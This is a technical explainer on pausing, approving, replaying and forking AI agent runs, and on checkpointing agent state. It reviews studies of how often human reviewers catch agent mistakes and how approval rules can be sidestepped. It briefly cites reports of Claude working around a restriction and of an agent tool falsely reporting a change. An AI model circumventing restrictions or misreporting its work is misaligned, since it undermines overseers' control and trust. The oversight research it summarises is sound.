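A program can cancel the whole run from outside, but doing so loses unfinished work. *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, a forum question from CxyZyr, describes a chat agent that cancelled runs this way when the user wanted to interrupt with a new message. When the conversation continued, part of it was always missing. The reply explains that LangGraph had not yet saved the output of the node that was running.

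LangGraph's option to stop after the current super-step avoids this loss, but if the fraud check takes 40 seconds, the employee may have to wait that long. According to LangChain's *Changelog*, developers can also set a time limit for a node. When the time runs out, LangGraph discards the node's output and may try again, depending on the retry settings. This suits a slow search but is risky for Pay, because the money may already be on its way.

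Eino combines the two methods. A program can request that a running graph stop and set how long to wait for its active nodes to finish. Eino keeps the results of nodes that finish in time. It stops the others, saves their inputs, and runs them again when the graph resumes.

None of these methods can recall a request that the agent has already sent to the bank. If the shop wants an emergency stop for payments, Pay could check a "stopped" setting in the shop's database just before it sends the money. An employee could then use that setting to block every unsent payment, whichever node each run is in.

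### The same approval in a plain loop

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agent loops, attaches the approval to a tool instead of a stage. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the developer marks a tool as needing approval, either for every call or only for calls that a function selects by checking their arguments. When a call needs approval, the run stops before the tool's code starts and returns a list of pending calls. A program can save the run as text, load it days later in another process, record an approval or rejection for each call, and continue. For long waits, OpenAI recommends also saving a version number in case the code changes.

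This approach covers every call to the payment tool, whereas the Review state covers only the route on which the developer placed it. LangGraph developers can get the same coverage by putting an interrupt inside the tool. But if the employee rejects a call in a plain loop, the model decides what to do next, while in the refund agent a rejection always leads to Notify.

The function that decides whether to ask for approval needs the same care as a guard. In one of OpenAI's examples, an email requires approval only if its subject contains the word "refund". The model writes the subject, so an email titled "Your money is on its way" would go out without approval. The SDK can also remember an approval and apply it to later calls of the same tool. This saves time when an agent looks up the weather in many cities, but with a payment tool, after someone approved one refund, the next refund would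 also go out without anyone reviewing it.

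## Does a human approval step catch the agent's mistakes?

In Review, the employee can stop the $120 refund but may not be able to see that it is wrong. Suppose the agent looked up the wrong order for this customer. The amount matches that order and the model's verdict sounds sensible, so the employee approves. The shop then pays money it doesn't owe, even though the pause worked as the developer intended.

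*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch a coding agent's mistakes. The 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants could read, test and edit the code, and the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily found the problem when a check failed and a comment explained why.

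Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though that second group had only six people.

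Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied oversight in a computational biology laboratory. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, they concluded that an overseer needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have control over it and step in early enough. An interrupt gives the overseer control and time to step in. Knowledge of what the system can do has to come from training, and the screen has to show what it is doing.

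### How often people say yes

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

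The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers catch mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, and someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

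In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's steps to 9%. Anthropic interprets these figures as a sign of growing trust, but adds that the agent asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may just have changed a setting they never liked. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

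Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave repeated approvals because they were tired or had to keep the work moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything in advance. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how risky advance approval is.

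### Experiments with planted mistakes

To find out how many bad actions people stop, a researcher has to plant some. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the people who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful to begin with.

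Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a model called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). However, Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. The test was also easier than some situations the classifier faces in practice. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

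People did much better in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the 18 actions it proposed went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions they saw, or 40%.

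Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. The unrequested actions also made up more than a third of all actions, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. A shop's refund queue is probably more like Anthropic's test.

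Another 35 participants wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, 60% of the unrequested actions in this group went ahead. Yan assigned some of these participants to the group directly instead of at random, to bring it up to size. People in every group reported a strong sense of control, so the employee's own impression of Review is poor evidence that it works.

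Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. An approval step would have the same problem if the employee could approve with one click but had to write a paragraph to refuse.

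*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. Three of the nine positive studies also had experts doing such tasks, and their evidence for the bias was weaker. An employee who handles refunds for a living and has to answer for them may therefore catch more mistakes than a paid tester does.

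### Sending fewer actions to review

If people tire, the developer can show them fewer actions. Here is an example with invented figures, in which an agent takes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are harmful. An attentive reviewer stops 60% of the harmful actions they see, and a tired one stops 10%:

| Who reviews what | Harmful actions reviewed | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer, all 1,000 actions | 20 | 12 | 8 |
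| Tired reviewer, all 1,000 actions | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Attentive reviewer, 100 actions picked by a good rule | 18 | about 11 | about 9 |
| Attentive reviewer, 100 actions picked at random | about 2 | about 1 | about 19 |

The number of harmful actions stopped is H × r × a, where H is the total number of harmful actions, r is the share that the rule sends to review, and a is the share of reviewed harmful actions that the reviewer stops. With the good rule, this is 20 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 10.8. Two of the harmful actions that go through are never reviewed.

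The benefit depends on r. The example assumes that a rule can catch 90% of the harmful actions while selecting only 10% of all actions. The shop's guard sends refunds over $100 to Review, which works well if the harmful refunds are mostly large, but a fraudster who learns the limit can avoid review by asking for $95. The example also assumes that the 18 harmful actions are as easy to recognise as the others, and that reviewing 100 actions does not tire the employee.

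The shop can't easily measure r either, because it would have to look for harmful actions among the 900 that nobody reviewed. With only two harmful actions in that group, a random sample of 100 would miss both about four times in five.

Yan's experiment included a nearly ideal rule for choosing which actions people review. For a third group of 44 people, a model picked 10 of the 18 actions, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the people who saw all 18, although they spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8. The selection didn't improve their judgment, but 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, and avoiding fatigue is the main reason to use such a rule.

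A rule also reduces wrong refusals. Yan's per-action reviewers blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. At that rate, someone reviewing all 1,000 actions would block about 58 harmless ones, but only about 5 under the rule.

### What the reviewer sees

Many approval prompts contain too little information for anyone to make a good decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval designs and found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of that paper's reports.

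For the $120 refund, the employee needs four kinds of information:

- the proposed action, including the exact amount and the account that will receive it;
- the evidence, meaning the customer's email and the order record themselves as well as the model's summary of them;
- the relevant state data, such as earlier refunds to this customer and the source of each value;
- the consequences, above all whether the shop can get the money back.

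*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends the last of these for permission prompts in general. An explicit state machine makes such a screen easier to build because the amount and order number are already in named fields.

There is reason to be careful about also showing the employee the state diagram with the path of the run highlighted. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge a web-browsing agent's answers using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list.

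These percentages are 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, and each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable. The refund agent's path from Read to Find order to Decide to Review looks just as reasonable when the agent has found the wrong order.

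Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list, linked each item to the agent's detailed record, and tested it on 12 other people. Participants who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard display. Overall accuracy hardly changed (77% with the new interface, 73% with the standard display). When participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

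Green ticks next to the requirements may have contributed to this confidence. A tick appeared whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't. In Review, a tick next to "bought within 30 days" should therefore come from code that compares the dates in the order record. If only the model has judged a point, such as whether a photo shows the damaged item, the screen should label the judgment as the model's and display the photo. The shop could also hide the model's verdict until the employee has formed their own.

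### Approving each step or watching the run

A person can let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described overseeing agents in several ways, including planning the work with the agent and monitoring it in real time.

An approval step lets a person check the action before the side effect happens. Without it, the bank moves the money seconds after Pay sends the request, and someone watching a dashboard would have to notice the mistake in that time. With it, the refund waits for the employee. Approval also forces someone to make a decision, whereas a person monitoring the agent who has stopped paying attention looks the same as one who has seen nothing wrong. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

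One argument for monitoring is that some mistakes are visible only across many steps. Ten refunds of $90 to one customer could each pass an approval step, especially if different employees handle them. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked without exceeding their permissions at any step. Monitoring also spares people from answering hundreds of prompts, so they can focus on the few moments that matter. It works best when the agent's actions are easy to undo, such as edits to a draft.

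In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but these did not help people as much with correcting a problematic action once it was visible. Chen and colleagues found that people stepped in when they recognised a moment as risky, and that having the controls was not enough to make them do so.

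For the shop, this suggests requiring approval for large payments, where a mistake is expensive and hard to reverse, and monitoring the rest, with an alert when one customer's refunds reach a large total. An approval state controls only the actions that pass through it, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction.

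### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight and logging for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A refund agent probably isn't on the list, but an agent that decides which customers can buy on credit could well be.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how a system behaved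 and identify risks.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone systems such as credit assessment is December 2, 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, it is August 2, 2028, as the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms.

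A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act pays too little attention to how design and working conditions cause the bias. The experiments support the second point, since participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the silent defects despite the warning about the checks.

Saved state can help a developer meet both articles. An interrupt lets the overseer step in, and the checkpoints around it record what the agent proposed and how the overseer answered. These checkpoints aren't necessarily an adequate log, since the developer may have deleted some of them or not saved the overseer's name. Even a complete record shows only that someone clicked "approve", not whether they would have noticed a mistake.

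To find that out, the shop has to test the employee as well as the software. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that can fail and needs direct evaluation. The shop could add invented refunds with known errors to the queue, block them from reaching Pay, and count how many the employee stops. It would need a fair number of them to estimate the employee's catch rate well. If the employee stops 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the employee stops 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

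## Do replaying and forking a run help people find its errors?

After an employee catches a wrong refund in Review, the developer has to find out where the run went wrong. Suppose the customer's email is about a jacket, but Find order returned an order for boots, and the model concluded that the shop owes $120. The wrong order may have caused the wrong verdict, or the model may have misread the return policy. With saved checkpoints, the developer can go back to just before the verdict, correct the order and let the agent continue. Developers like being able to do this, but there is little evidence so far that it helps them find more errors. A single re-run can also easily mislead them.

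### Replay and fork in LangGraph

According to LangChain, LangGraph has two ways of going back. A replay continues from an earlier checkpoint as it stands. A fork first creates a new checkpoint with edited data and continues from that one. In outline:

```
c ← the checkpoint whose next node is Decide

replay:
    run the graph from c

fork:
    c2 ← update_state(c, order = the jacket order)
    run the graph from c2
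```

In both cases, Read and Find order don't run again, because the checkpoint already contains their results. Decide and the nodes after it run again, with new model calls and new requests to outside services, so the developer should disconnect the real payment system first. Even in a replay, Decide may reach a different verdict on the same order. If the run reaches Review, it pauses for a new answer, even though an employee answered the first time. Replaying from the last checkpoint of a finished run does nothing, because there are no nodes left to run.

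A fork keeps the original checkpoints, so the developer can compare the two branches. But a fork can start only where LangGraph has saved a checkpoint. If the developer had put Find order and Decide inside a nested graph, LangGraph would by default treat that whole graph as one step, and the developer could go back only to the point before both.

### Which node does an edit come from?

LangGraph treats an edit as the output of one of the graph's nodes and continues with whatever follows that node. The developer can name the node. If they don't, LangGraph uses the last node that updated the state, according to LangChain's *update_state* reference page. In the checkpoint before Decide, that node is Find order, so Decide runs next, as the developer wants.

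The choice can change the outcome of a test. Suppose the developer takes the checkpoint after Decide, where the verdict is that the shop owes a refund, and changes the amount from $120 to $40:

| The edit counts as coming from | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Find order | Decide runs again, with a new model call |
| Decide (the default) | Pay runs, because $40 is below the limit for review |
| Review | The run continues past Review, as if the employee had already dealt with the case |

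If several nodes updated the state in the same super-step, LangGraph can't determine which was last and raises an error unless the developer specifies one. A new thread has no last node, so a developer who sets up a test case by hand also has to specify one.

LangGraph also passes the edit through the channel's reducer, like any other update. If the reducer joins lists, LangGraph adds a corrected list of notes to the old one instead of replacing it, and the model's input still mentions the boots.

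### Playing back a recording

A program can also rerun the agent's code and return the recorded result for every model and tool call, as a durable execution engine does after a crash. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) distinguishes this from two weaker properties: keeping the same events in the same order, and rebuilding the state data from those events. Unlike LangGraph's replay, this playback makes no live calls.

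Playback reproduces the original run without calling the model again, which helps with faults in ordinary code. If the code that reads amounts turns "1,200" into 1.2, it will do so on every playback, and the developer can step through it line by line. But the recording contains only the model's responses to the original prompts. If the developer swaps the boots for the jacket and plays back the run, Decide receives the old verdict, which the model reached by reading about boots. The developer can therefore use a recording to test a fix only up to the first model or tool call that the fix changes.

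In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly a recorded run stops matching what the agent would do after a change of model. Developers often use recorded runs to evaluate routers, programs that choose which model handles each step of an agent's work. This assumes that if another model had taken over at step 10, the remaining steps would have been the same. Gonuguntla forked runs of a coding agent 30% and 70% of the way through and let a different model continue.

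When the swap came early, the next action differed from the recording in about three quarters of cases. On average, the two runs matched for only the first 3% to 8% of the recorded actions after the fork. Gonuguntla also used recorded runs to predict whether the swapped runs would solve their tasks. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real result was a success. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. Five cases are few, and the models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own, but the actions diverged in all six sets of runs.

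### Why one successful fork proves little

Suppose the developer forks the refund run, replacing the boots order with the jacket order, and Decide now gives the right verdict. The model's answer can vary between runs, so Decide might have given the right verdict with the boots order too. To find out whether the edit made the difference, the developer also has to rerun the unedited checkpoint more than once.

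Here is an example with invented figures. From the same checkpoint, 6 of 20 unedited re-runs reach the right verdict, and 14 of 20 edited ones do. The gap is 40 percentage points, and its standard error (a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance if the developer repeated the whole test) is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.145

or about 14.5 points. A 95% confidence interval goes from roughly 12 to 68 points, so the edit very probably helps, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. If the developer had run a single edited fork and it had succeeded, that would have been weak evidence, because a success happens 30% of the time without the edit.

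Trying several edits until one works makes the problem worse. If five edits do nothing, the chance that at least one will seem to work is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. *VERSE* (2026), a system that repairs coding agents automatically, counts a repair only if a second re-run also solves the task. In the refund example, a useless edit would pass that test 9% of the time.

The number of runs a developer needs depends mostly on how large an improvement they want to detect. These figures give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level:

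| Success without the edit | Success with the edit | Runs needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | about 21 |
| 30% | 50% | about 90 |
| 30% | 40% | about 350 |

All of these runs start from one customer's case, and they can show that the jacket order changes this verdict. But if the developer has rewritten the instructions in Decide, the new wording may help in this case and harm other refunds, so the developer needs to test it on checkpoints from many cases, including some that the agent already handles correctly.

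The same randomness affects ordinary software tests of agents, which may pass once and fail the next time with no change to the code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls for tests that check how results are distributed over repeated runs, and for better ways to replay a recorded run exactly.

### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the model's temperature to zero seems like an easy way to remove the randomness. A model computes a score z_i for every token i that could come next, and the probability of choosing that token is

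P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

where T is the temperature. As T gets closer to zero, the probability of the token with the highest score gets closer to one. At zero, the software simply takes that token, so the same scores always produce the same text.

But the scores themselves vary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives two causes. Providers process requests from many users in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the result. Successive requests may also go to different graphics chips. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines that identifies batching as the main cause, because the load on the server changes all the time and the batch size changes with it.

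Batch size matters because computers round after each operation, and a different batch size can change the order in which they add numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text.

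*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these variations on several kinds of chip. They were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A refund agent's verdict would therefore vary most in borderline cases, which are probably the ones the developer most wants to investigate.

For every fork of an agent run that switched to a different model, Gonuguntla ran another with the same model, no edits and a temperature of zero. With the smaller of the two models, 90% to 96% of these unedited forks took different actions from the original run at some point, compared with about half with the larger model. The two models also used different compressed number formats, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the format rather than the model.

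Different actions don't always lead to a different result. None of the 359 unedited forks changed whether the agent solved its task, although the models succeeded so rarely that a change was unlikely. Still, a developer can't assume an unedited re-run will repeat the original run. *Pollard* (2026), a paper on a system for controlling and replaying agents, calls independent re-runs on hosted models "new stochastic experiments rather than exact replays".

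### Making many forks affordable

If the developer needs 20 or 350 runs of each kind, it helps that a fork repeats only the steps after the checkpoint. Li, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGit*, calculate the saving for someone who wants to try every combination of options. Their tool adds commits, reverts and branches to LangGraph, modelled on Git, the program most developers use to keep versions of their code. For a workflow of n steps with x_i options at step i, the number of steps to run is

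- n × x₁ × x₂ × … × x_n, if every combination starts from the beginning;
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x_n, if combinations share their common steps.

In their experiment, an agent searched for research abstracts and then wrote an introduction, an analysis and a discussion. There was one way to search and two prompt styles for each piece of writing, which gives eight combinations. Running each combination from the beginning takes 4 × 8 = 32 steps, while running the steps they share only once takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15.

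Li and colleagues found that LangGraph with AgentGit finished faster than plain LangGraph and two other frameworks. AgentGit probably saved time by running branches in parallel, since LangGraph used almost as many tokens with it as without it and can already continue from checkpoints on its own. Li and colleagues also write that LangGraph deletes later results when it returns to an earlier checkpoint, but LangChain's documentation contradicts this.

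The experiment also illustrates a risk of sharing steps. All eight reports depended on the same search, and each introduction was used in four of them. If one introduction happened to be poor, it would lower the scores of all four, and repeating only the last step wouldn't reveal this. In this experiment, the scores for different combinations of prompts hardly differed.

*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's files as well as its transcript in one branching history. It returns to an earlier state about five times as fast as the standard commands of Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolation. Forking also reduces model costs, because all branches begin with identical text and the provider can reuse its cached processing of that text. With two or more branches, about 95% of the text came from the cache.

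Supervising agents fork the runs in Yu and colleagues' experiments. In one experiment, a model reads the records of failed runs and suggests changes to the agent's workflow. For each change, it names failed examples that the change should fix and other examples whose results must not get worse. Shepherd then forks the old runs at the first step the change affects and reruns them only from that point.

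On a set of programming problems, Shepherd's method raised the share of correct solutions from 30.7% to 51.0% in 117 minutes. MetaHarness, an optimiser that reruns the whole workflow, reached 40.0% in 217 minutes. But GEPA, another optimiser that doesn't use Shepherd, reached 48.7% in only 73 minutes. On a harder set of command-line tasks, only Shepherd's method improved on the starting point, from 31.2% to 35.2%. These results compare whole optimisers, so they don't isolate how much the forks contributed.

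Yu and colleagues also used forks to train models. During a practice run, a supervising agent picked a step, and the system ran four more branches from there. Since the branches shared the same beginning, any difference in their results came from later steps. One model trained this way solved 39.4% of the command-line tasks, compared with 34.2% after ordinary training, and a second solved 37.2%, compared with 33.8%. These differences are about as large as the reported spread between repeated tests.

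In a third experiment, a supervisor watched two coding agents work side by side, and the share of pairs that passed rose from 28.8% to 54.7%. That is weak evidence about forking, because the supervisor mostly sent the agents advice. A single agent that did both jobs passed 57.2% of the time.

### What developers did with AGDebugger

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied people who used forks for debugging. They first interviewed five developers at Microsoft who had built teams of agents. The developers complained that they had to read conversations of 50 to 100 or more messages, couldn't stop a run and change it, and had to start over to test each fix.

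Epperson and colleagues then built AGDebugger, which saves every agent's state before the team processes each message. A user can reset the team to any earlier message, edit that message and let the run continue as a new branch. A diagram shows the branches side by side.

AGDebugger works on agents that have no declared graph. They send each other messages through a shared queue, and one agent, the Orchestrator, plans the work and directs the others. The tool needs only a way to save and restore each agent, so forking a run doesn't require explicit stages. (For the agent that browses the web, it saves just the address and the position on the page.)

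The study used two questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. One asked how many at bats a certain New York Yankees player had in 1977, and the other asked which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents consistently got both wrong. The failed runs were 71 and 90 messages long.

In the first part, six participants looked for the errors in two runs, using the full tool for one and a version without resets or the diagram for the other. They had 15 minutes for each run and spent about 10 of them reading before they edited anything. They described the errors equally well with both versions. Five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit and reset messages. This was the study's only direct test of whether forks help people find errors. It found no benefit, but with six participants it could have detected only a large one.

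In the second part, eight new participants received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen added more specific instructions, such as telling the browsing agent to sort a table before reading the first row. Half of the rest simplified a message, and the other half changed the plan.

Two of the eight got the right answer, and both had edited a message near the start of the run. Since the agents normally failed these tasks, a success after an edit is stronger evidence that the edit helped than it was in the refund example. But Epperson and colleagues don't report how often unedited re-runs from the same points succeeded. If only 5% did, and the edits had no effect, 24 attempts would still produce two or more successes about a third of the time.

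Participants rated resetting and editing messages 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, higher than any other feature. They said it helped them understand what the agents were doing. One difficulty was that some participants didn't know how the agents worked inside and asked for things the agents couldn't do. For example, the browsing agent can carry out only one action per instruction, but participants told it to visit three websites.

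The other difficulty was that participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had made any difference. The many earlier messages may influence the model more than the edited one does, and its responses vary even without an edit. One participant ended up writing instructions in capital letters. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times, which AGDebugger users had to do themselves.

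### Finding bugs with AgentStepper

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for coding agents. The debugger can pause an agent before and after every model call and tool call, and the developer can then edit the prompt, the response, the tool's arguments or its output. It also records how each tool call changed the code the agent was working on. Hutter and Pradel connected it to three existing agents, SWE-Agent, RepairAgent and ExecutionAgent, by changing 39 to 42 lines in each.

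Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper on twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates. Half used AgentStepper and half read the ordinary log files. On 14 questions about what an agent had done, the two groups scored almost the same, 67% with AgentStepper and 64% without. The participants then looked for a bug in each of two agents' programs. Leaving out one person who already knew the two agents, the AgentStepper group succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the log file group in 2 of 12. AgentStepper's users also reported less frustration, 2.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.4.

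The samples are too small to support Hutter and Pradel's claim that the difference is statistically significant for both bugs. For each bug, three of five people found it with AgentStepper and one of six found it without. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Combining the two bugs makes the evidence stronger, but the attempts still come from only eleven people.

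The improvement probably came from AgentStepper's display of the actual code changes after each step, not from forking. In one of the bugs, RepairAgent's tool reported that it had changed the code when it hadn't. AgentStepper's users could see that nothing had changed, while the log contained only the success message. All participants worked with finished runs that Hutter and Pradel had loaded in advance, and nobody paused a live agent or edited a prompt.

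## What must be saved besides the agent's own state?

A developer at the shop asks a coding agent to speed up the page where customers request refunds. In ten steps, the agent deletes a file that looks unused, installs a newer version of a library, restarts the test server and opens the page in a browser. The page is broken, so the developer rewinds the conversation by ten steps. This removes the steps from the transcript, but the file is still missing, the new library is still installed, and the server and browser are still running. The agent therefore plans its next edit for the program as it was before these changes.

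Rewinding an agent's conversation without its files can be worse than not rewinding at all. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks. The agent completed 62.2% of them when it could only continue from its current state, and 43.9% when it could rewind its conversation but not its files.

### Five layers of state

| Layer | Example | How a program can save it |
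|---|---|---|
| Transcript and state data | Messages, tool results, the current stage | A checkpoint like LangGraph's |
| Long-term memory | A note from last month about how the shop names its files | A copy of the memory after each change |
| Files | Source code, installed libraries | A snapshot of the folders |
| Processes | The test server, the browser | A copy of their memory and open connections |
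| Remote services | A database at another company, a sent email | The agent's computer can't save these |

A LangGraph checkpoint covers only the top row. That is almost enough for the refund agent, which edits no files and affects the world mainly through remote services. A coding agent also needs the rows for files and processes. A browser's state falls under more than one row, because a half-completed form is in the browser's memory while a shopping basket is usually on the website's server. Restoring the browser brings back the form but does not change the basket.

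The saved layers also have to come from the same moment. According to *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), if only the files are restored, a running program still has the contents of the newer files in its memory, and if only the program is restored, it continues with files that have changed since it was saved. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files removes the report, but the database changes remain. Planarian takes its snapshots between tool calls, when no tool is halfway through a change.

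### Saving files without copying them all

The simplest way to save files is to copy the whole folder, but this is slow if the folder is large and the agent saves after every step. Most systems use copy-on-write instead. The saved version and the working version share the same files, and the system copies a file only when the agent first changes it.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a file system that works this way. Suppose the coding agent wants to try three fixes for the refund page at once. BranchFS gives each attempt its own branch, where it can edit and delete files without affecting the others. The original folder is read-only in the meantime. The first attempt to pass its tests commits its changes to the original, and BranchFS invalidates the other two because they started from a version that is now outdated. BranchFS can't combine the results of several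 branches.

Creating a branch in BranchFS took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 for 1 MB. In the ordinary mode, reading a large file was about five times slower than without BranchFS. A second mode, which bypasses BranchFS for unchanged files, reached 82% of the speed without it. BranchFS also doesn't force a branch's changes onto the disk until the commit, so a power cut could lose the changes from an attempt still in progress.

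BranchFS doesn't save running programs. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux function that would branch processes along with the files, but they have not built it.

### Saving running programs

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) is a Linux tool that saves a program's memory, threads and open files to disk and can later restore the program from them. This takes time if the program uses a lot of memory. Linux can also fork a process, creating a second process that shares the first one's memory through copy-on-write. Forking is nearly instant, but it copies only the thread that requested it, so the copy of a program with several threads may crash or hang.

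DeltaBox uses both. At each checkpoint it forks the agent's process and freezes the copy, while CRIU writes a backup to disk in the background. It also makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty layer on top for new changes. To restore, DeltaBox switches back to the old layers and forks the frozen copy. If several threads are still running at the checkpoint, it relies on the CRIU backup alone.

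Dong and colleagues compared average times on coding tasks:

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, restart the agent and repeat its commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
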